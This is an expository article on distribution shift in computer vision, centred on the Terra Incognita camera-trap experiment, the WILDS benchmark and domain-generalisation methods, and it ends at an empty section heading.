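# Vision models on data from other places, times and people: geographic, temporal and user-population distribution shift

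## What it means for data to come from a different place, time or group

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a program to name the animals in photographs from ten camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The program got 19% wrong on new photographs from those ten cameras and 41% wrong on photographs from nine other cameras in the American Southwest.

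The task and the list of species were the same for both sets of cameras, and only the source of the photographs differed. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data on which people use or test it. A distribution is the statistical pattern behind a collection of images, meaning how often each sort of picture and each label turns up. The usual way to test a model assumes that this pattern never changes. A researcher shuffles one collection of photographs, trains the model on most of it and tests it on the rest. A good score is evidence that the model works on more photographs from the same source, but poor evidence that it works on those from another source, or domain, such as a different camera, country, decade, hospital or person with a phone. Researchers call test data from the training sources in-distribution and test data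 from elsewhere out-of-distribution.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X be an image and Y its label. P(X) is how often each image occurs, P(Y) is how often each class occurs, and P(Y given X) is the probability of each label for a given image. P(X given Y) describes what the members of a class look like.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the distribution of labels for a given input, P(Y given X), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons of them. The pictures look different, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat". A coyote in front of a hillside the model hasn't seen before is a milder case.

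In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X given Y) stays the same. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95% of coyotes and 60% of bobcats at every camera. At a camera where 90% of the animals are coyotes and the rest are bobcats, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. At one where 30% are coyotes and the rest are bobcats, its accuracy is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5%. The 21-point difference comes entirely from the mix of species.

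Concept shift is a change in P(Y given X) because the meaning of the label has changed. Camera traps take photographs in short bursts, and Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, note that some ecologists give every frame in a burst the animal's name, even the frames it has already left, while others label frame by frame. The same picture of empty grass is then "coyote" for one ecologist and "empty" for another. If all the training cameras followed one habit and all the new cameras the other, that would be concept shift. (In their data both habits occur on both sides, so Koh and colleagues treat the matter as noise in the labels.)

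Label shift can also change P(Y given X) for ambiguous images. Suppose coyotes and bobcats are equally likely to appear as a dark blur. At the camera with 90% coyotes, such a blur is a coyote nine times in ten, and at the camera with 30% coyotes, three times in ten. The probability differs because the mix of animals differs, even though "coyote" means the same thing at both cameras. If every image has one certain label, label shift leaves P(Y given X) unchanged, so the same change can count as both covariate shift and label shift.

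The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Label shift on its own is fairly easy to correct. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate the new class frequencies without labelling any new images. Suppose that coyotes and bobcats are the only animals in the example above, so that the classifier mistakes 40% of bobcats for coyotes. At the second camera it will label 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40 = 56.5% of the photographs "coyote". An ecologist who knows the two rates from the old data can count these labels, solve 95p + 40(1 − p) = 56.5, and recover p = 0.3, the true share of coyotes. She can then retrain the model with each species weighted to match. The method depends on each species looking the same at both cameras.

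The standard correction for covariate shift also uses weights, giving more weight to training images of a kind that is more common in the new data. But *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that this works only if every kind of image in the new data had some chance of occurring in the old, since otherwise the weight would have to be infinite. A view of a hillside that no training camera ever faced had no such chance, so weighting does little for a model in a new place. Concept shift is even harder to correct. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, the images would be unchanged and no method could detect the swap without new labels.

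Real cases usually involve more than one kind of shift, a point Holzinger and Colletti (2026) make about change over time in *Drift Happens*. For example, a new wildlife camera has its own background, lighting and mix of animals.

### What to compare the new score with

A model may score lower on new data partly because the new test set is harder, so the drop alone doesn't show how much the shift hurt performance. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which farmers plant more densely in some regions than in others. Tightly packed wheat heads (the spikes that hold the grain) are hard to tell apart, so a model might do badly on dense fields even if it had trained only on them. Measuring the effect of the shift therefore requires a control, which estimates how well the model would have done without the shift.

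Koh and colleagues apply several controls side by side in WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice rather than ones researchers create by adding noise or changing colours. Six of the datasets consist of images: camera-trap photographs, tissue slides, microscope images of cells, overhead pictures of wheat, and two sets of satellite images. The others contain online comments, product reviews, computer code and molecules. Koh and colleagues discuss five controls.

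| Control | Trained on | Tested on | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | New sources | New sources | Needs a great many labelled images from the new sources |
| Mixed-to-test | Old and new sources together | New sources | One model must fit both, so it may score too low |
| Train-to-train | Old sources | Held-out images from old sources | Old and new images may differ in difficulty |
| Average | All groups | All groups, for comparison with the worst group | The worst group may be harder in itself |
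| Random split | A random part of all the data | The rest | The test images differ from those in the real comparison |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but Koh and colleagues could not use it for any of the ten datasets because most of the labelled data came from the training sources. They preferred mixed-to-test where they could run it. For the camera traps they settled for train-to-train, arguing that several hundred cameras were split at random between training and testing, so neither side should be much harder than the other.

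The measured effect of a shift can depend heavily on the choice of control. The wheat model trained on European fields scored 77.1% on other images from the same fields and 51.2% on images from North America and Australia, a gap of 25.9 points. Koh and colleagues then replaced some of the European training images with an equal number of the new images, half of the total, and tested on the other half. The mixed model scored 63.3% there and the European model 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points. Perhaps half of the original gap therefore arose because the new fields were harder. The exact share is uncertain, because a model that has to fit all the continents at once may score lower than one trained only on the new regions.

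Train-to-train can also understate the loss. For the microscope images, it gave a gap of 6.0 points, while mixed-to-test gave 9.9. The held-out images from the old experiments happened to contain slightly more of a cell type on which the model does badly, which lowered the control score and made the gap look smaller.

Sometimes the control rules out the shift as the cause. Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations. But training models specifically on the worst-scoring groups did not reduce the differences, and the worst-scoring racial groups, Black and Hispanic pedestrians, already made up more than 90% of the stops. The more likely explanation was noisier data for those groups, possibly because of biased policing.

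Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the shift caused a large drop in performance. For instance, they looked at object recognition in street scenes from different places but left it out because performance did not fall much. WILDS is therefore good evidence that large losses occur in real applications, but it provides no evidence of how often they do.

### Sources the model never met, and groups it met rarely

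Data can differ from the training data in two ways that call for different treatment. Koh and colleagues describe any dataset as a mixture of domains, $P = \sum_d q_d P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution of domain d and $q_d$ is its share of the data. They call the problem domain generalisation when the model is tested on a domain that had a share of zero in training, such as a new hospital or camera. In subpopulation shift, the domain was in the training data but had a small share, as with a poorly covered region, and the question is whether the model serves it as well as the others.

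A developer has some examples of a rare group and can give them more weight in training. There are no examples of an unseen source to weight, so the developer hopes that a model that performs well on many sources has learned what they share. Standard training ignores the sources and minimises the average error over all images. Koh and colleagues compared it with three methods that use the source labels. CORAL penalises a network when the means and covariances of its internal features differ between sources. IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between sources. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss at the time.

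On the six image datasets, none of these methods beat standard training by more than two points, and some did far worse. The clear gains came on the online comments, where the worst group was a small minority of the training data. Accuracy on that group rose from 56.0% with standard training to 70.0% with Group DRO. Simply balancing toxic and harmless comments in training gave 69.2%, so the more sophisticated part of Group DRO added little.

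The two situations can also occur together. In one of the satellite datasets, the test images come from later years than any training image, and models are judged by their score in the region where they do worst, although every region appears in training.

### Reading the scores

Accuracy is a poor guide when some classes are rare, and in wildlife work the rare species are often the ones that matter. Macro F1 is the common alternative. For a class such as "bobcat", precision is the share of the model's "bobcat" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of bobcat images that the model labels "bobcat". The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight.

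If the camera with 90% coyotes took 1,000 photographs, the classifier would find 60 of the 100 bobcats but also call 45 coyotes bobcats, so its F1 score would be 0.59 for bobcats and 0.95 for coyotes. Averaging the two scores gives a macro F1 of 0.77, well below the accuracy of 91.5%. At the camera with 30% coyotes, macro F1 is 0.70, a fall of 7 points, while accuracy falls by 21. Macro F1 reduces the effect of label shift but doesn't remove it, because precision depends on how common each class is. Koh and colleagues add that macro F1 also depends on which species appear in the test set.

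Worst-group performance is a model's score on the group, such as a region, where it does worst. It shows failures that an average would hide, but it is noisy because the worst group is often small. The standard error of an accuracy measured on n test images can be as large as √(0.25/n), which is 1 percentage point for 2,500 images and 5 points for 100. Picking the lowest of several noisy scores also tends to make the worst group look worse than it is.

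A loss in performance can be expressed as a generalisation gap or as a relative error increase. The generalisation gap is in-distribution performance minus out-of-distribution performance, in percentage points. The relative error increase is the rise in error divided by the error on familiar data. Suppose one system's error goes from 2% to 6% and another's from 20% to 30%. The first has the smaller gap, 4 points against 10, but the larger relative increase, 200% against 50%, so which system looks more robust depends on the measure. An ecologist can use the gap to estimate how many extra mistakes to expect per hundred photographs. The relative increase shows how much the error rate on familiar data understates the error rate on new data, and it easily becomes large when the starting error is small. The two measures can also disagree in real results. When Beery and colleagues cropped their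 photographs to the animal, the gap roughly halved in points while the relative increase grew from 115% to 140%.

### Pretrained models

Most vision models now start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general collection of images. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled images of the task. Koh and colleagues built their camera-trap model this way, starting from a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs of everyday objects and animals. A lighter option is to freeze the pretrained network and train only a simple classifier on its features. Zero-shot use applies the pretrained model without any labelled images of the task.

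Zero-shot classification became common with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and later models like Google's SigLIP. These models learn from images paired with captions, mostly from the web. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, another does the same for each caption, and training makes the two lists more similar when the image and caption belong together and less similar when they don't. To classify an animal, a user writes a short caption for each candidate ("a photo of a coyote", "a photo of a bobcat") and picks the one whose numbers are closest to the image's. Rather than classifying zero-shot, Holzinger and Colletti froze CLIP and SigLIP and trained a linear classifier on top, which separates the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. With all these models, it is harder to be sure that test data is unseen, because a tester can know that a camera or country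 was absent from the labelled images used for fine-tuning but can seldom tell whether similar pictures were among the captioned images used for pretraining.

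## Twenty camera traps in the American Southwest: the Terra Incognita experiment

Every camera-trap photograph comes with a record of which camera took it, so researchers can tell which places a model has trained on. Beery and colleagues used these records in 2018 to measure how well models trained to recognize animals at one set of sites did at another. Their models are now several generations old, so the scores below are weak evidence about current systems. Researchers still use the images and the comparison, and *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on real-time wildlife alerts, calls camera-trap imagery "a reference case of distribution shift".

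### Why camera traps

Photographers choose what goes into their pictures. They look for good light, focus on the animal, center it in the frame and mostly find it where it usually lives. Beery and colleagues used cows to illustrate the problem this can cause for recognition models. Clarifai, a commercial recognition service, labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For one photograph of cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another, the closest label was "mammal". The beach may have caused these failures, but so may the light, the pose or the photographer's style, which also differ between the pictures.

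Camera traps remove several of these possibilities. A sensor takes the picture, so nobody chooses the moment or the framing. The camera stays in one place, so the background changes little from one image to the next, and the light varies in a regular way with the time of day and the weather. Beery and colleagues also kept to a single region, so that the plants and animals would be much the same at every site. What differs between two sites is then mainly the background and the lighting, along with the camera itself. (Their sample photographs come from three types of camera, two with infrared light and one with a white flash.)

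Ecologists also needed the answer for their work. Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2019) report in a companion paper, *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset*, that the biologists they worked with labelled about three images a minute and spent close to 500 hours per project, which comes to some 90,000 images. At some sites, up to 70% of the photographs showed no animal, because the wind, a passing car or a hiker had set off the camera. A program that needs thousands of new labels at every new site saves little of this work. Norouzzadeh and colleagues had already reached 94.9% accuracy on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection from 225 cameras in Tanzania, but none of the earlier work that Beery and colleagues reviewed had tested a program at a site it hadn't trained on.

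### The images and the split

The photographs came from the US Geological Survey and the National Park Service, whose cameras had supplied 243,187 images from 140 sites. Beery and colleagues picked 20 of the sites at random and called the resulting dataset Caltech Camera Traps-20, or CCT-20. It has 57,868 images, each labelled with one of 15 classes or as "empty". Some classes are single species, such as coyote and bobcat, and others are groups, such as birds and rodents. One of the 15 is "car", according to the class list in Beery's doctoral thesis, *Where the Wild Things Are* (2023).

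Each time something triggers a camera, it takes one to five frames at about one frame per second. Biologists had already identified the animals. Beery and colleagues then paid online workers to draw a bounding box, a tight rectangle, around the animal, with at least three workers for each image. They kept poor pictures, so many animals are dark, blurred, far away, half hidden behind a bush or so close that only a leg is in view.

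Beery and colleagues call a site in the training data a cis-location and any other site a trans-location. They divided the images as follows.

| Part of the data | Cameras | Days | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | Even | 13,553 |
| Cis validation | The same 10 | Even | 3,484 |
| Cis test | The same 10 | Odd | 15,827 |
| Trans validation | 1 other | All | 1,725 |
| Trans test | 9 others | All | 23,275 |

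The validation images helped to decide when to stop training. A network that trains for too long begins to fit accidental details of its training images, and the best time to stop may differ between old and new sites. Beery and colleagues therefore saved two versions of each model, one chosen by its score on the cis validation images and the other by its score on the trans validation site, so the trans results already benefit slightly from images taken at a new location.

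They alternated training and test days because a single cut-off date would have mixed seasonal shift with the shift between locations. The vegetation and the mix of species would have changed between the training and test images, and the model would have made extra errors even at the cameras it was trained on. Alternate days share a season, so the cis test comes close to measuring performance without any shift.

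This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also makes the cis test unusually easy. A raccoon that walks past a camera on an even day may well walk past again the next day, in front of the same bush in the same light. An ecologist who trains a model on one year's photographs and uses it on the next year's would probably see more errors at familiar sites than in the cis test, and so a smaller difference between familiar sites and new ones.

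### Classification at old and new sites

Beery and colleagues fine-tuned Inception-v3, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify the animals. In the first experiment, the model chose among the 15 classes and "empty", and it misclassified 20.83% of the images at the training sites and 41.08% at the new ones. The researchers suspected that learning to tell empty scenes from occupied ones might push the model to memorise each background, so they removed the empty images and trained it again. The error rates barely changed, at 19.06% and 41.04%.

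They then cropped every photograph to its bounding box and trained a classifier on the crops. The error fell to 8.14% at the training sites and 19.56% at the new ones. According to Caltech's web page for the dataset, people had drawn the boxes used for these crops. A working system would have to find the animals itself, and would make some additional mistakes doing so.

Biologists who can't make out an animal in one frame often look at the frames before and after it, so Beery and colleagues also scored whole sequences, in two ways. The most-confident-frame rule counts a sequence as correct if the most confident prediction among its frames is correct. The oracle rule counts a sequence as correct if the prediction for at least one frame is correct. The oracle rule requires knowing the right answer, so nobody could use it in the field, but it gives an upper limit on the accuracy that picking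 the best frame could achieve.

| Input | Scoring | Cis error | Trans error | Gap in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Single frame | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 115% |
| Whole image | Most confident frame | 17.70% | 34.53% | 16.8 | 95% |
| Whole image | Oracle | 14.92% | 28.69% | 13.8 | 92% |
| Cropped animal | Single frame | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 140% |
| Cropped animal | Most confident frame | 7.06% | 15.77% | 8.7 | 123% |
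| Cropped animal | Oracle | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.5 | 118% |

Beery and colleagues write that the best case is a 92% increase in error, for cropped animals under the oracle rule. But their table shows that error rising from 5.52% to 12.06%, an increase of 118%. The 92% figure is for whole images. Beery's thesis repeats the original sentence unchanged.

On single frames, cropping halved the percentage-point gap in error between the training sites and the new sites, but raised the relative increase in error. It removed 57% of the errors at the training sites and 52% at the new sites. Removing the same share of errors everywhere would shrink the gap by that share and leave the relative increase unchanged. The relative increase rose because cropping removed a slightly larger share at the training sites.

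### How much of the loss comes from the background

Because each camera is fixed and each site has its own mix of animals, a network could lower its training error by learning to associate a particular hillside with opossums. This shortcut would still work on the odd-numbered days at the same camera, but at a new camera it would be useless, or misleading if the new hillside resembled an old one. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a paper on recognising British wildlife, gives this as the main reason for the 2018 result. The explanation is plausible, but the 2018 experiments support it less firmly than the paper suggests.

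The crops come closest to a test, but they removed most of the background and enlarged the animal at the same time. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. According to *The Labeled Information Library of Alexandria* (LILA BC), a repository of conservation data, the CCT-20 images are at most 1,024 pixels on a side. An animal 100 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel-wide image shrinks to about 29 pixels when the whole image is resized to fit the network, while a crop keeps all 100.

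The scores at the training sites suggest that this mattered a great deal. Error there more than halved when the background was taken away, although accuracy should have fallen if the classifier had been getting many of its right answers from the background. Any loss from removing that shortcut must have been smaller than the gain from a larger and less cluttered view. At the new sites, a larger view and the absence of a misleading background would both reduce errors, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the 21-point improvement.

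The crops do show that scenery away from the animal can't explain everything, because a classifier that never saw most of it still made 2.4 times as many errors at new sites. Each box still contains some grass and branches around the animal, so a little of the shortcut may remain. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (Vyskočil and Picek, 2024) removed that background too, by cutting out the animal along its outline. With three newer networks, the gap between old and new sites was 10 to 15 points for crops and 11 to 17 points for cut-outs, so the remaining background made no clear difference. However, the new-site scores come from one camera, and the cut-outs were often poor in infrared images and for small animals.

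Other methods tried to stop networks from using the shortcut during training. Beery and colleagues trained a network to name the species while making it hard to tell from the network's features which site an image came from, but saw no improvement. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, altered the training images and penalised the network for relying on pixels outside the animal's box. They measured AUC, which is how well a model ranks images of a class above the others. Their best combination raised AUC at new sites from 70.2 to 74.0, but raised it slightly more at familiar sites, from 82.1 to 86.9. These results are evidence against the background being the main cause only if the methods stopped the networks from using it, which is hard to verify.

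Better evidence that networks can depend on backgrounds when the data encourage it comes from other images. Chang and colleagues also tested an ordinary network on pictures whose backgrounds had been swapped. The network got 71.0% right when the new background came from another image of the same class, and 51.5% when it came from a random different class. Both sets involve the same kind of cutting and pasting, so most of the 19.5-point difference must come from the misleading background. Nobody ran an equivalent test on the 2018 classifier, so the size of the effect in that experiment is unknown.

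### Detecting animals

Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal. The detectors had a single class, "animal", so they did not distinguish between species. They were two versions of Faster R-CNN, a standard design at the time, one built on the ResNet-101 network and the other on Inception-ResNet-v2. Both had already been trained to detect everyday objects using COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs.

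The score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with a hand-drawn box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Two boxes of equal size just pass if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. To compute the score, one sorts all the predicted boxes from most to least confident and, after each box, computes the precision and recall of the boxes so far, with recall measured against all the animals in the images. The average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A detector that ranks a correct box for every animal above all its mistakes scores 100%. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes, and here there is only one class.

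In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for ResNet-101 and the second for Inception-ResNet-v2. In the last column, the error is 100 minus the mAP.

| Scoring | Cis mAP | Trans mAP | Fall in points | Relative increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 77.1 / 77.6 | 70.2 / 71.4 | 6.9 / 6.2 | 30% / 28% |
| Most confident frame | 84.8 / 86.2 | 84.1 / 85.4 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 5% / 6% |
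| Oracle | 95.0 / 95.0 | 92.1 / 93.1 | 2.8 / 2.0 | 56% / 39% |

Moving to new sites hurt detection far less than classification. The detectors lost six or seven points on single frames and almost nothing under the most-confident-frame rule. Beery and colleagues found that the mistakes were often in frames with poor light, blur or camouflage, and a sequence usually contains at least one easier frame. They inferred that the detectors handled difficult frames better at sites in their training data.

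*Recognition in Terra Incognita* summarizes the sequence result as error rising by only about 5%, but that is true only of the most-confident-frame rule. Under the oracle rule, mAP also falls by less than three points, but error rises by 39% to 56% because it started so low. For ResNet-101, it rises from 5.05 to 7.87.

The same caution applies to comparing the detectors' 30% with the classifiers' 115%. A 20% error means one wrong answer in five for a classifier, but 100 minus the mAP has no such simple meaning for a detector. The detectors also used larger images and were built on a different image collection. The comparison does support the conclusion that finding an animal transfers more easily than naming it, and later systems run a general detector such as MegaDetector before a regional species classifier. But the 2018 detectors weren't ready to do the job unaided. When they were set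 to find 95% of the animals, they accepted so many doubtful boxes that only 1% were correct.

### Other explanations for the gap

Label shift could also have raised the error if the new sites had more of the difficult species. Beery and colleagues counted the images of each class in the two test sets and found similar distributions, so they concluded that the class mix probably didn't explain the higher error. The check is useful, but it pools all the sites, while the shortcut described above operates at each site separately.

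Suppose that 90% of the animals at one training camera are coyotes and the rest are bobcats, and that the proportions are reversed at another. A model that recognised only the camera, and always named its most common animal, would be right on 90% of new photographs from those two cameras. At two new cameras with the same pair of mixes, it would have to guess and would be right about half the time. Accuracy would fall by 40 points even though coyotes and bobcats are equally common overall in both tests. Similar overall proportions therefore rule out ordinary label shift between the two test sets, but a model may still have learned which animals to expect at each training camera.

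The next possibility is that the model had too few training images. Beery and colleagues plotted each class's error against its number of training images and fitted a line to the points. (Error here is one minus the area under the precision-recall curve, so the figures differ from those in the classification table.) On the fitted lines for cropped animals, a class needed about 500 training images to reach 5.33% error at the training sites and about 10,000 to reach the same error at new sites. For whole images, the same two training-set sizes gave 18% error. Beery and colleagues summarised this as a twentyfold increase in the data required.

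The factor of 20 is a rough extrapolation. The lines account for only about a quarter of the variation between classes (the average r² is 0.261). They also compare different species, and a common species may be easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to how often it appears. In addition, 10,000 images would be about three-quarters of the training set, so the line for new sites probably extends beyond any class in the data. The lines do show that error falls as examples increase, and that it is higher at new sites for the same number of examples.

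A more direct test varied the number of images from each training site. The classifier for cropped animals got 80.6% right at the new sites with a quarter of the images, 83.0% with half, and 83.4% with all of them. Quadrupling the number of images from the same ten sites therefore raised accuracy by less than three points, mostly in the first doubling. Beery and colleagues concluded that collecting more images per site would not close the gap.

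Even the small gain from quadrupling the data may be partly chance. In the paper's main results, the same kind of classifier trained on all the images had 80.4% accuracy (19.56% error), three points below the 83.4% in this experiment. That difference is as large as the gain itself, and the supplement doesn't explain it. Chang and colleagues trained most of their models three times on the same split and found that scores at new sites typically had a standard deviation of one to three points. The exact shape of the improvement therefore doesn't mean much, but the conclusion that more of the same images helps little still holds.

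Beery and colleagues also varied the number of training sites, using one, two, three, five and ten. With equal numbers of training images per class, performance at new sites was stable beyond two training sites. Ten cameras are still very few, and Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more. They kept the number low to study what a model can learn from a handful of places. The results also changed little when they repeated the experiment with two other validation sites, so the choice of validation camera was not responsible for the result.

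None of these checks addresses the small number of test sites. The trans test has 23,275 images, which is plenty for measuring the error at its nine cameras, but nine cameras are a small sample of new places, and the main results pool them into one score. The trans validation camera gives an idea of how much places can differ. When Vyskočil and Picek tried nine newer networks on whole images from it, eight scored below the 59% that the 2018 network had averaged over the nine test cameras, and the lowest scored 36%. Differences in training may account for some of that, but a tenth camera could evidently have been much harder than the average of the other nine. Errors roughly doubled at the nine test sites, but how much they would rise at another site is much less certain.

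### Pattern matching and concepts

Beery and colleagues drew the broad conclusion that current systems were "glorified pattern-matching machines" and not intelligent visual learners. A system that had learned from its examples what makes an animal a bobcat would recognise one on any hillside, while a pattern matcher would recognise only what resembles the examples it has stored.

Several of the results fit this description. Errors doubled at new sites even though the species were the same, and more photographs from the old sites hardly helped. But the results fit a milder account equally well, in which the network had learned real features of each species from too narrow a range of views. Ten cameras show animals from ten heights and angles, and another thousand photographs from the same cameras add few new ones. Beery and colleagues show one failure in which the classifier took a bobcat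 in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84, and another in which it mistook a bobcat for a cat in all three frames of a sequence. One would expect such mistakes from a network that had learned only some of a bobcat's features.

The successes are also hard to reconcile with the broad conclusion. A classifier given only cropped images of animals was right about four times in five at sites not in its training data. Common species contribute most to that figure, so it may hide much worse results on rare ones, but a network that had only memorised its training sites could not have done so well. The detectors are even harder to reconcile with the conclusion. They were neural networks trained on the same ten sites, and under the most-confident-frame rule they worked almost as well at new sites as at old ones. If they too were only matching patterns, then matching patterns can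 be enough to generalise, at least when the task is to find an animal of any species.

Beery and colleagues concede that they don't know how well a person would do on single frames, since the biologists who labelled the images could look at the whole sequence. A person who had spent weeks looking through photographs from ten cameras might do better on those ten than on others. Without human scores to compare with, a gap between old and new sites doesn't show that the system lacks something human learners have.

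Deciding between the two accounts would require changing one thing at a time, for instance by showing the classifier the same coyote, at the same size and in the same pose, in front of a familiar hillside and then an unfamiliar one. But in CCT-20, a new site changes the background, the viewing angle, often the camera type and probably the individual coyote as well.

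## Camera traps in new regions and on new continents

In 2018, Beery and colleagues trained on only ten cameras and expected that training on many more would narrow the gap between old and new sites. iWildCam2020-WILDS, the camera-trap dataset in WILDS, has 243 training cameras. Koh and colleagues assembled the dataset from photographs supplied by the Wildlife Conservation Society, and it contains 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries. Each image has one of 182 labels. About a third of the images are labelled "empty", and the common animals include the ocellated turkey, the impala and the ocelot.

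Koh and colleagues split the cameras at random, with 243 for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing. They also set aside photographs that the training cameras took on other days, to measure performance at familiar sites. Because the split is random, most test cameras are probably in countries that also have training cameras. The dataset therefore tests performance at new sites more than on new continents.

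With standard training, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet had a macro F1 of 47.0 at the training cameras and 31.0 at new ones. Its accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. Macro F1 counts every species equally, so rarer species probably account for much of its drop.

The size of the gap depends on which cameras are in the test set. At the 32 validation cameras, which were also new to the model, accuracy was 62.7%, nine points lower than at the test cameras, and macro F1 was 37.4, six points higher. Koh and colleagues explain that the validation cameras took fewer empty pictures and that the two sets don't contain the same species. A different selection of cameras could therefore change the 16-point gap by several points.

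Lighting, color, camera angle, background, vegetation and the frequency of each species all vary from one camera to the next. Koh and colleagues suspect that these differences together lead the network to associate particular animals with particular places. The number of training images per camera is also very uneven, ranging from 1 to 8,494 with a median of 194. With every label weighted equally in training, macro F1 at the new cameras fell to 26.2.

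### Three methods that use the camera labels

Koh and colleagues also tried CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on iWildCam, treating each camera as a separate source. All three methods modify the average loss that standard training minimizes,

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights, and $\ell$ a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Let $R_d$ be the same average over the images from camera d alone.

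CORAL acts on the features, the list of numbers that the network computes for an image just before it chooses a label. At each training step, it takes images from a few cameras and computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $C$ of the features for each camera. For every pair of cameras a and b, it then adds a penalty to the average loss:

$$\lambda\left(\lVert \mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2 + \lVert C_a-C_b\rVert_F^2\right).$$

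The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, which pushes the network to drop features that reveal which camera took the image, such as the color of a hillside. But if one camera records mostly impala and another mostly turkeys, good features should differ between the two, and the penalty also discourages those differences.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) allows the features to differ but requires one final classifier to be the best choice for every camera. The usual version multiplies the network's output scores by a dummy number $w$, fixed at 1, and adds

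$$\lambda \sum_d \left\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R_d(w \cdot f_\theta)\big|_{w=1} \right\rVert^2.$$

The expression inside the bars is the slope of camera d's loss as $w$ changes. Suppose dry grass is associated with impala at some cameras but not at others. A network that relies on the grass will be underconfident at the first group, where raising $w$ would reduce the loss, and overconfident at the second, where lowering $w$ would reduce it. Both slopes are then far from zero, so the penalty is large. A feature such as horn shape should be equally reliable at every camera, so relying on it adds little to the penalty.

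Group DRO replaces the average loss with the highest loss on any one camera, without adding a penalty term. Training solves $\min_\theta \max_d R_d(\theta)$, where $R_d$ is the loss on camera $d$. To do this, the algorithm gives each camera a weight $q_d$ and minimizes $\sum_d q_d R_d$. After each step, it multiplies each weight by $\exp(\eta R_d)$, where $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

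| Training method | Macro F1, training cameras | Macro F1, new cameras | Gap | Accuracy, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 71.6% |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 10.7 | 73.3% |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 7.3 | 59.8% |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 13.6 | 72.7% |

Only CORAL scored higher than standard training at the new cameras. Its lead was 1.8 points, and the standard deviation across repeated runs of standard training was 1.3 points. CORAL also narrowed the gap between scores at the training and new cameras by 5.3 points, but 3.5 of those points came from scoring lower at the training cameras. IRM had the smallest gap and by far the lowest scores, so a small gap is a good result only if the score at new cameras is also high.

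The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the three methods. Koh and colleagues chose most of the training settings for standard training and reused them for the other methods, tuning only the penalty weights of CORAL and IRM. Each training step also used 16 images, by default eight from each camera, so CORAL and IRM could compare only two cameras at a time. Eight images give a very rough estimate of the covariance of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, and Koh and colleagues suspect that small samples also distorted the IRM penalty. The scores are therefore good evidence against these implementations, but less so against the ideas behind them.

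### How to choose among trained models

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reported a similar failure in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced DomainBed, a common testing framework for such methods. One of its tasks uses photographs from four Terra Incognita cameras. A model trains on photographs from three cameras and is tested on those from the fourth. This is repeated with each camera held out in turn, and the score is the average of the four accuracies. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the same kind of network for every method and made the same number of attempts to find good settings for each.

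Standard training scored 46.1%, CORAL and IRM 47.6% each, and Group DRO 43.2%. The 1.5-point lead of CORAL and IRM over standard training is within experimental uncertainty.

Those scores come from models that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected using held-out images from the three training cameras. When they instead selected models by accuracy at the fourth camera, standard training reached 53.0%, ahead of all three alternatives. The selection rule made a difference of about seven points, far more than the choice of method did. An ecologist with a new camera can't select models by their accuracy there without first labelling photographs from it. If a researcher tunes a new method on the test camera and compares it with a standard model tuned on the training cameras, most of the apparent improvement may come from the tuning.

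Koh and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting models on the 32 validation cameras, which are separate from the training and test cameras. On iWildCam, the benefit was small. Standard training scored 31.0 on the test cameras when they selected models this way and 29.8 when they selected on familiar cameras, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

### Larger pretrained models

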